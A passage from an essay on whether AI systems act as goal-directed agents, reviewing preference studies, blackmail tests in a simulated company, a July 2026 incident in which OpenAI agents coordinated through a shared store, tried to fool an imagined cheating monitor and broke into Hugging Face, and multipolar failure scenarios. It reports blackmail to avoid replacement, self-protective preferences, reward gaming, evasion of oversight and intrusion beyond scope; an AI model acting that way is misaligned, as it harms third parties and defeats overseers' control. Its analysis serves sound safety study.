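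Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by force, but they also gave lower scores to futures in which someone had reversed their preferences, which resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity. Mazeika and colleagues point out that these scores don't show that current models actively resist such changes, and answering "A" or "B" has no consequences for a model.

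These results count against the view that models merely repeat scattered opinions from their training text. But the test shows only that a model's choices are consistent when it is asked one kind of question. As with the coherence theorems, this leaves open whether the same ranking would guide the model in other contexts.

### The same choice inside a different task

People using a language model rarely ask it simply to choose between two states of the world. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put the choice inside a task. They added a line before the question saying that the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. After the options, they added an instruction to reason within that task before answering. In a fifth, neutral context, they gave the model only the question. They tested five models, ranging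 from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected over 1.2 million choices.

One experiment asked five models to compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and found a significant difference in 37% of cases. For Llama 3.3 70B, which they also tested with reworded questions, changing the context had a significant effect in 37% of cases and changing the wording in only 10%. All five models moved towards favouring countries in the Global South when they wrote a video script, and towards the Global North when they had no task.

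The other experiment repeated the utility test with 50 outcomes, and its results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The overall rankings hardly changed between contexts. The average correlation between two contexts was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order, so a model that puts saving a life above receiving money in a news article will very likely do the same in a school essay. Within a subject, the order was much less stable, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when it wrote a school essay, but for none of them in a news article, a Reddit post or the neutral context.

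How much more a model values one outcome than another also changed across contexts. Trhlik and colleagues set the score for "no change" at zero and divided one outcome's score by another's. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Between two contexts, the ratio typically differed by a factor of 1.55. For some pairs it changed more than thirtyfold, probably because a score was close to zero, where a slight change greatly affects the ratio. These ratios differ somewhat from the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues reported, which compared numbers of lives.

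Both studies could be right about larger models, because a capable model may choose consistently within a task and also be better at adapting its choices to a new one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest Llama was the least, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

A defender of the agent picture could compare the model to a ghostwriter, who expresses different opinions in a politician's speech and a teenager's blog without changing her own. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user expects. The comparison is reasonable, but it also weakens the earlier evidence. If answers in a video script reflect only what suits the script, answers to a bare question may reflect only what suits a questionnaire. An observer would have to test the model as a coding agent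 to learn what it would do in that role.

### Stated reasons and actual choices

The general principles a model endorses are not a very good guide to its choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, such as whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. They then gave the models specific cases, such as completing a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he". They measured the gap between the probability that a model endorsed a principle and the probability that it followed that principle in the cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

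These figures probably overstate the inconsistency, because some of the general questions don't match their cases. One question asks whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner, but its case tells the model that it is Peter and asks whom he likes. Another asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in one of its cases a car would hit two people to spare five. Someone could accept sacrificing one person to save five and reject sacrificing two without contradicting himself.

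In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models from four families choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes such as safety. From 400 of these problems they estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute, then used the weights to predict its choices in 100 new ones. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time. But when a model named the attribute that had mattered most, its answer matched the estimated weights only 61% of the time. Naming one of the four at random would match about a quarter of the time, so the models' reports contain some information. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the estimates.

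This supports the earlier caution about the PocketOS coding agent, which told engineers that it had guessed instead of checking. A model can make choices in a fairly regular way and still describe badly how it makes them. To find out why the agent deleted the database, an investigator would learn more by running it again without the credentials problem than by asking it.

### Values as a spread of answers

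Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that a model's values are better described as a distribution than as a point, because models give different answers to the same question. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, covering 625 scenarios, and placed the answers on ten dimensions from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, such as power, tradition and self-direction. They compared the results with about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey.

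On one account, a model's answers vary from run to run around a stable centre that is hard to move with instructions alone. This would explain why the same model can seem both inconsistent and hard to steer. The model's weights, the prompt and its reasoning on a particular run all influence the answer. The models' centres were close together, and most were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other.

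Zhang and colleagues also report that 11 of 21 representative models varied less than any national population, and take this as a sign of how ordered the models' values are. The comparison is misleading because a country contains millions of people who disagree. One person's answers to the same survey, taken many times, would also vary less than a country's. Part of their evidence for the swings is also weak, because it comes from guessing which emoji belongs to a social media post, a task that has little to do with values.

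A stable centre keeps the agent picture useful for predicting a model's average behaviour over thousands of answers, and perhaps for noticing when retraining has changed that behaviour. The picture is less useful for predicting a single run, such as the one that deleted the bookings at the dental software firm.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

In a blog post, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that this kind of variation should change what people fear from AI. He said the usual story, in which a superintelligent system takes over the world to make paperclips, assumes "supercoherence", meaning that the system consistently pursues one goal. He argued that a system could also do harm because it pursues no consistent goal. He pointed out that humans, apparently the most intelligent animals, are often "a hot mess" of conflicting and changing objectives.

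He and his co-authors later tried to measure this. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run a model many times on the same task and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes, and close to 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent.

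Suppose the dental firm tests three models on two clean-up jobs, many times each. A run scores 1 if the live bookings survive and 0 if they don't, and the right result is always 1. For each job, a model that succeeds with probability *p* has an error of 1 − *p*, made up of a squared bias of (1 − *p*)² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Adding up the two jobs gives:

| Model | Success on job 1 | Success on job 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
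|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Models A and B lose the bookings equally often, but A always fails at the same job, so the firm can predict its failures and avoid giving it that job. Model C is by far the safest and also has the highest error-incoherence. This is possible because error-incoherence describes what a model's errors are like and doesn't measure how many it makes.

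Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks, and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But error-incoherence was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, although both were about equally accurate. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to a question about being disconnected, which is hard to reconcile with a firm aim of avoiding shutdown.

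The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as these models grew, which suggests that they learned what the goal was before they learned to reach it reliably.

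Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the pseudonymous blogger RobertM (2026) argued that this conclusion went much too far. He objected that the paper's measure has little to do with what people normally mean by coherence, since a very capable system that rarely errs could score as highly incoherent, as model C does. He also argued that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and the paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

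Sohl-Dickstein defended the main result, replying that size doesn't reliably make errors more consistent and that the link between task length and consistency is very robust. If variance dominates, he argued, a model that pursues an unintended goal won't pursue the same one in every instance or at every time. RobertM had complained that the paper ignores a model that deliberately behaves well during tests. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would count as bias, because such a model would consistently bring about a result nobody wants. He is right about what the model would do after it stopped pretending, but its consistent error would not show up during the tests, so a low bias score is little reassurance against that danger.

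Another blog post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the result on reasoning length. For many questions, a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, so the questions themselves might produce the pattern, regardless of the model. This is a good objection to the claim that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent. It doesn't affect the prediction that errors will vary more in longer attempts, which may be all a firm needs to decide how long to let an agent run alone.

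The finding matters for the goal-directed account because power-seeking takes many steps. Inconsistent errors can accumulate over a plan that lasts for months unless the system notices and corrects them, which systems that complete long tasks must do to some extent. Hägele and colleagues also warn that their tasks had clear right answers. They expect consistent errors to matter more as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, since a better model will get closer to the wrong target.

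### Blackmail in a simulated company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic described tests in which a model seemed to have something at stake, as it does not when answering a multiple-choice question. The model handled email for an invented company and had a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic ran scenarios like this on 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

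How often models used blackmail depended heavily on the set-up. Some models still did so when they faced replacement but the company shared their goal, though not when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. In another version, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

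On one interpretation, the scenario revealed an existing motive to avoid replacement or protect the goal. Nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, and models from rival companies chose the same means, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted. On the other interpretation, the scenario created the motive. The experimenters supplied the goal, the threat, the secret and the deadline, and left few alternatives to blackmail. A model that has learned to continue stories could recognise that this one was leading to blackmail. Timaite and Castelle's complaint about deception experiments also applies here, since the prompt had already cast the model as someone with an aim to defend.

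Either a hidden motive or role-play could explain the difference between real and test situations. A model hiding a motive would behave better when it suspected a test, but a model playing a part might also play it more fully when it treated the story as real. The runs were also grouped by what the model said about its situation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Freedman and Toni's results are a further reason not to treat the model's stated reasoning as a record of its motives.

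The blackmail tests show that some models are disposed to use a secret against an executive when threatened with replacement. The executive would suffer the same harm whether the model "meant" it or was following a script. But the tests don't show that the model has an aim of its own that persists across contexts. An experimenter could look for such an aim by leaving out the assigned goal, offering several harmless ways to delay the replacement, and checking whether the same model protects itself in settings very different from the office scenario. A low rate of blackmail in a later model would also be hard to interpret if its developer had trained it on similar stories.

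### Why copies are different from colleagues

Suppose the dental software firm has three copies of the model review every deletion and decide by majority vote, and each copy wrongly approves 10% of dangerous deletions. If the copies' mistakes were independent, the majority would approve only 2.8% of dangerous deletions. But if something in the weights made every copy misjudge the same 10% of cases, the majority would still approve 10%, and adding more copies would not help.

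Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions over groups of up to 32 runs. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so groups of ten had about a tenth of the variance of single runs, while bias stayed the same. Averaging many runs of a model therefore reduces the errors that differ between runs but not the errors that its copies share.

Human reviewers share errors too, especially if they learned from the same manual or fear the same manager. But they also have different memories and habits, and one of them may have lost a database before. Copies of a model have identical weights, so they share whatever tendencies training produced. Retraining can also change thousands of copies overnight, which no training course could do to a firm's staff. Using a rival developer's model as the reviewer should help, though perhaps less than the firm hopes. Mazeika and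 colleagues found that the utilities of different developers' models become more alike as the models get larger, probably because they learn from overlapping data. Hägele and colleagues also cite evidence that the errors of more capable models tend to coincide.

A network account of agency has to allow for weaknesses shared by copies of the same model. Actor-network theory describes networks of very different things, such as a gun, a citizen and a lobby, in which a weakness in one part need not appear in the others. If copies of one model write the code, review it and answer customers' complaints, the same weakness may appear in all three jobs. An investigator who followed only the links between the copies could miss it, because the copies would fail together even if they never exchanged a message.

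However, the deployment contexts that Trhlik and colleagues studied shifted the same model's choices in different directions, so a copy that writes video scripts and one that reviews deletions may behave less alike than two copies that both review deletions. Choices should be most strongly correlated among copies that do the same job with the same instructions, which is how firms tend to use them.

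### A shared tendency and a shared project

One model can show the same tendency in thousands of offices, and this correlation between copies partly supports the view of the model as a goal-directed agent. But it doesn't mean the copies are working together. Thermostats from the same factory will all turn on the heating on a cold night without helping one another.

The evidence for aims that last over time is also thin. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 immediately or more money up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly. They stress that this gives considerable weight to the distant future, as a system would need to do to invest in gaining power. But hyperbolic discounting is also the standard explanation for why someone may prefer $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve,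 then change their mind and take the $1,000 when the year is up. An agent like that would have trouble keeping to long-term plans.

On present evidence, language models keep a broad ranking of values across situations, such as lives before money, together with habits that depend on the task. None of these experiments gave a model a real chance to gain power, so they can't rule out a lasting aim that would guide its behavior in that situation, but they don't support assuming one either.

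A more direct test would be to stop a coding agent halfway through an unrequested side project, then start a fresh copy on the same files with a different task. If the new copy resumed the project even after the experimenter removed any notes about it, the aim would probably be in the weights. If it resumed the project only when it found the notes, the aim would be passing from one copy to the next through the files. In practice, instances can also write to one another while they work, as many did in an incident in July 2026.

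## What did 1,200 AI agents do in the Hugging Face incident, and which picture explains it?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to write to one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day as the investigation, also covers the warning signs of the previous two months.

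### From a request for help to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The test gives each agent a target program with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into this way, which the test's developers had not intended.

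From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave text in the store for other agents to read, and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, the agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

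Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned a passing score. But under their instructions only the intended flaw counted, and after reading the research paper on ExploitGym they concluded that a second AI model would check their records for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to fool one.

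Some of the agents tried to find records on Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. The next morning it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal data, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days later.

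### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the message board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This second agent became the board's best-known coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and had fallen to about 5% by July 11. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and when Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

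The coordinator was influential but hardly in command. Other agents sent nine in ten assignments, and different coordinators ran most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. They named an "owner" for some shared files, and used the words HOLD, STOP and VETO to restrain one another. In one team, a file disappeared and its owner stopped replying. A teammate had a backup but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the backup when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate. In a less impressive case, an agent proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead.

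Some conventions spread by copying. At least two agents independently thought of setting up a personal mailbox, and others copied the second one. After an agent posted under another's name by mistake, several began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Sacrifices and refusals

Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task. For example, an agent could break its target program to see whether an easier version the agents had prepared would replace it. If it didn't, that agent would have no target left. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer.

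One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another told it that its own score was already worthless, but the result could "save hundreds". In its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons, the reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness and decided to keep the promise. In another experiment, the volunteer's record ends just after the test, and the other agents warned everyone not to repeat it.

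These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the calculated flag, because the imaginary examiner would find it in their records. An agent with more to lose was sometimes less willing to make a sacrifice. One had invented a device to send information about the scorer back to the board after an agent had finished, but removed it minutes before submitting its own task because it decided the risk to its score was too high.

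Refusals were much rarer. One agent recognised the activity on Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but refused to restart or delete the company's servers. A third had access to someone's email account and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Apparently the same agent that had found the credentials and the way into Hugging Face vetoed this as social engineering, or manipulating people to gain access.

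A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. One noted that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports, citing OpenAI, that when some agents objected to a task on ethical grounds, others continued in their place. Individual refusals therefore offer very little protection when hundreds of other agents can do the same job.

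### The explanation from a shared aim

On the agent picture, the agents did all this because they wanted to satisfy the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer's code, information about the scorer or access to the scorer, and 89 were interested in solutions or records from private datasets.

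This aim, combined with the mistaken belief about an examiner, explains why the agents kept working after they had the flags and why they warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task. Someone who took Dennett's intentional stance could have predicted both, but someone who knew only how OpenAI had really set up the scoring would have expected the agents to submit their flags and stop.

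The agents also knew they were exceeding their task. SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by two OpenAI employees, quotes one agent's reasoning after it noted that the attack was out of scope: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If the agents had simply misunderstood the limits, we would expect them to stop once they had stated them correctly.

The strongest evidence for the agent picture comes from what happened after OpenAI removed an earlier message board. Agents had been leaving notes in the software store since May. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the notes, and it also restricted what agents could do there. By July 8, new agents had found another way to leave messages. This happened at least twice, about five hours apart, and the agent that founded the main board didn't know about the first time. This is roughly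 the test of starting fresh copies without notes, and the copies began leaving messages again.

The habit may well have been in the model's weights, in which case it could have moved with the model from one network to the next. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the attack had trained during the period when agents had the earlier board and unintended internet access. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying it trained this model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The habit seems to be a way of handling difficult tasks, though, and there is no sign that the agents wanted to attack Hugging Face before they were given a hacking test.

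### The explanation from the surroundings

*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) gives a blunt version of the network picture. Horatau, a security engineer, regards the incident as an operational failure. OpenAI isolated the agents from one another, then gave them all access to a shared component connected to the network. Security engineers have known about this kind of mistake for decades.

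OpenAI's report contains plenty of support for him. On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. On May 12, another agent that lacked a file left a note asking for it, and the next day other agents started to find such notes. In late May, an internal team saw the message board and the agents' forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which the responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store, but the leaders of the response did not grasp the board's importance, and testing resumed on July 7.

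The number of agents also matters. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would think of leaving a note for the others. A developer that tested 300 agents one at a time would have a 3% chance of seeing this. With 20,000 agents running, the chance that at least one does it is 86%, and one is enough if the others can all read the note. A tendency too rare to show up in ordinary testing can therefore determine what a large group does.

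The great majority of the agents never joined the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 or more, at most 6% joined. Many of the others ran on the same models as those that did. The agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, so an observer would have needed to know an agent's task as well as its weights to guess whether it would take part.

Finally, the agents together achieved things that none could have achieved alone. An agent stops running when it submits its task, so it can never watch the scorer run. But one agent obtained the beginning of the command that ran the scorer by leaving a device behind for the others. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached several of the board's milestones by itself. This resembles the navigation team that Hutchins studied, whose abilities differed from those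 of its members. It is less clear how much the coordination helped. The agents never found a general way past the examiner they imagined, and they would have done better to submit the flags they had on the first night.

### Was the board an agent?

The agents on the message board more or less shared a purpose, so one might ask whether they were a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. They used vetoes and countdowns as a crude way to decide what the group would do. Knowing the board's purpose would also have helped somewhat in predicting what individual agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined the attack, although they had many different tasks.

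But nothing on the board combined the agents' views into a single consistent one. Several coordinators gave orders at once, agents overwrote one another's work, and a veto counted only if it arrived in time. The agents were more like a crowd with a few good habits, though they had far more in common than the members of most crowds. Nearly all were copies of two models and probably had the same weaknesses.

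### What each picture would have predicted

On July 6, supporters of both pictures would probably have predicted that OpenAI's repairs wouldn't hold, so the outcome doesn't favour either picture. Supporters of the goal-directed picture would have expected a persistent model to find another way past the obstacle, while supporters of the distributed picture would have pointed out that the impossible tasks and the shared store were still there.

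They would have disagreed about whether to replace the model or to set solvable tasks and remove the shared store. OpenAI could have tried each change separately, but it deactivated the research model after the incident, and the investigators could not run it. They estimate that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, for about 5%. These shares don't show which model was more likely to join, because they also depend on how many copies of each OpenAI launched.

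The agent picture would have led few people to expect the sacrifices. An agent that cared only about its own score would have let others take the risks and then used their results, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the classified sample showed a motive of helping their peers, so a defender of the picture could not say that agents usually joined because they wanted all of them to pass. Training offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI allows agents to delegate work to one another in a fraction of its training and test runs, and an agent that has learned to accept assignments from other agents may do so even when nobody has authorised them.

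The network picture does not easily explain the effort the agents made. A poorly isolated store gives an agent an opportunity, but an ordinary testing program with the same opportunity would have returned an error message and stopped. Horatau explains how the agents could get out, but not why hundreds of them spent days trying. The surroundings also don't explain why one agent refused to take part when others in much the same position joined.

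OpenAI moved from one kind of explanation towards the other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and later as the work of models that resort to misaligned strategies when tasks are hard. The later description names a tendency in the model and the condition that brings it out, and it fits the evidence better than either explanation alone. It also suggests that OpenAI could have prevented the attack in more than one way, such as by removing the impossible tasks or training the model to report them.

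### How independent was the investigation?

Much of this account depends on what OpenAI chose to share. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, over three visits. OpenAI restricted the dates they could examine to a few days in July, a limit that Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they mark in the text. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

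They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had already called for OpenAI to publish the complete records so that other researchers could study them. That would make it less necessary to take the report on trust. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to this at the time.

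The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. Knowing these two things would help most in determining how to divide the blame between the model and its surroundings.

The investigators also relied heavily on AI for the analysis, because they had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One suggested that a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code was less worrying because it had been approved on the message board. The investigators could not rule out that the copies had misled them. At least 96 records contained output that the agents had faked, although all the cases found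 were small tests.

The basic facts are fairly certain, since the messages survive. The counts of motives are much weaker evidence. They come from an AI system's reading of what other AI systems wrote about their reasons, and models often describe their own choices inaccurately.

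## Can a catastrophe come from a system that nobody steers?

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one research model, which OpenAI could deactivate. Some AI safety researchers worry about catastrophes that nobody could stop by deactivating one model, because the harm would come from many companies, governments and AI systems, each doing more or less what someone had asked of it.

In Carlsmith's argument, the AI system itself plans and has strategic awareness, but people can supply both. A government could own a system that is superb at hacking but makes no plans, while officials decide when to attack and what to hide. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, worked like this on a small scale. Somebody is steering in such cases, so other people at least know whom to oppose. It is harder to see how a catastrophe could happen with neither a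 person nor a machine in charge.

### Targets that stand in for what people want

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano began by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are not. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it soon sees whether he does. It can't learn this way how to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help worked.

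Reported crime is another of his examples. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report half of them. If the police prevent 100 burglaries, reports fall from 500 to 450. If they instead make the reporting form so tedious that victims report only 40%, reports fall to 400. A system that searches for the largest drop in reports will choose the tedious form, even though it makes nobody safer.

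Institutions already pursue measurable targets like this. Christiano expected machine learning to make the problem much worse, because it can search through a huge number of strategies. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People would notice and choose better targets for a while, but eventually that job would also become too complicated for them, and they would hand it to systems that also pursued measurable targets. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Because people really would be getting richer for a time, they might never agree that anything had gone wrong.

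In Christiano's story, no single system has a plan, but many of the parts have slightly wrong goals because each pursues a stand-in for what people want. He offered the story as a picture of what happens if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. Solving it would remove much of the problem, but it would not help where the operator wants the wrong thing, as a police chief might if her career depended on the number of reports.

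The other half of Christiano's post is closer to the agent picture. Training tries many behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well because good performance is a way to gain it. Such systems would behave well until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. A war or a cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures. This can happen only if some of the systems have misaligned goals. People could protect themselves by relying less on automated systems, but that would require a considerable sacrifice. Christiano also noted that a society good at fixing small failures may never experience the medium-sized one that would persuade it to make that sacrifice.

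### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, introduced processes that tend to continue whichever agents carry out the steps, using the example of a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The group will usually get there even if one friend wanders off for a moment, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Changing the whole group's mind may be an easier way to keep one friend away from the restaurant than changing hers alone. Critch thought the same could be true of AI, so that fixing or shutting down one company's system might achieve very little.

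His main example is a story about a "production web":

1. Competing developers sell software that advises managers, and it soon manages the staff directly.
2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so nearly all of them automate.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade with one another, until together they need nothing from companies outside the web.
4. One of them builds software that improves the management software, and within a few years machines replace almost all the human workers.
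5. Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail.
6. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. Even the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them quiet.
7. By the time people agree that the companies threaten them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

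Critch then changed the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules, and the strict countries loosen theirs. The ending stays the same because competition still rewards whoever produces faster. The variations illustrate the idea well, but they are weak evidence for it because Critch wrote all the endings himself.

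Critch accepted that one could describe the same events as the combined behaviour of many agents, and compared the two descriptions to chemistry and biology. Looking at the agents suggests giving each of them a strong preference against harming people, while looking at the process suggests reducing the competitive pressure. Critch wanted both remedies. He declined to call the process itself an agent because he expected this to cause confusion.

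Critch's account also adds a forecast to the network picture, which actor-network theory does not provide. Critch claimed that many links in a network are replaceable, so an observer who knows the pressure can predict the direction of change without knowing who will do what. The forecast would be wrong if companies often kept slow human checks and prospered.

### Would well-aligned systems warn people?

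The ending is hard to explain if the companies serve their shareholders, who also need air and water. If the program running a company tried to do what the board wanted, it would warn the board of the danger and work as hard to secure drinking water as electricity. It could also help draft an agreement with rival companies, whose programs would have the same reason to want one. A supporter of the agent picture can therefore argue that Critch described ordinary misalignment in many places at once. His text partly supports this reading, because the companies' real objectives are products of training that nobody fully understands.

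The reply is that a warning doesn't change the incentives. Suppose two companies each decide whether their boards will review the program's decisions. Reviews slow a company down, so skipping them wins customers from a rival, though it also leads to costly mistakes. The company's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, depends on both choices:

| | Rival reviews | Rival doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
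| Company reviews | 10 | 4 |
| Company doesn't review | 14 | 7 |

Each company earns more by skipping reviews, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and earn 7, although both would have earned 10 by keeping them. Two honest programs could explain this to their boards, and each board would still have a reason to stop reviewing. A penalty of 5 for skipping reviews would solve the problem, because a company that skipped them would then earn 9 instead of 10 if its rival kept them, and 2 instead of 4 if its rival skipped them too.

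Aligned systems could be a great help in designing such a penalty and checking who complies. But thousands of companies in many countries would find it much harder to agree than two would, and competition law may forbid them from agreeing to slow down. By the time the danger becomes clear, a board may also have told its program to stop consulting it.

Competition might matter less than the table suggests if looking after people is cheap. Suppose two equally large companies earn 10% a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, and the other spends 1% of its returns on human needs, so it grows by 9.9% a year. After a century, the first is only about 10% larger. This is a strong answer to the claim that competition must eventually eliminate people. It applies less well to the early years, when the main drawback is the time it takes to consult people. If a company loses most of its contracts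 because it waits for its board, it may soon fail, however little it spends on human needs.

The objection therefore succeeds against the end of Critch's story but not the middle. Aligned companies have no reason to use up the oxygen, but their boards could still give up, one sensible decision at a time, the ability to check what the companies do, and later find that they can't get it back.

### When institutions stop needing people

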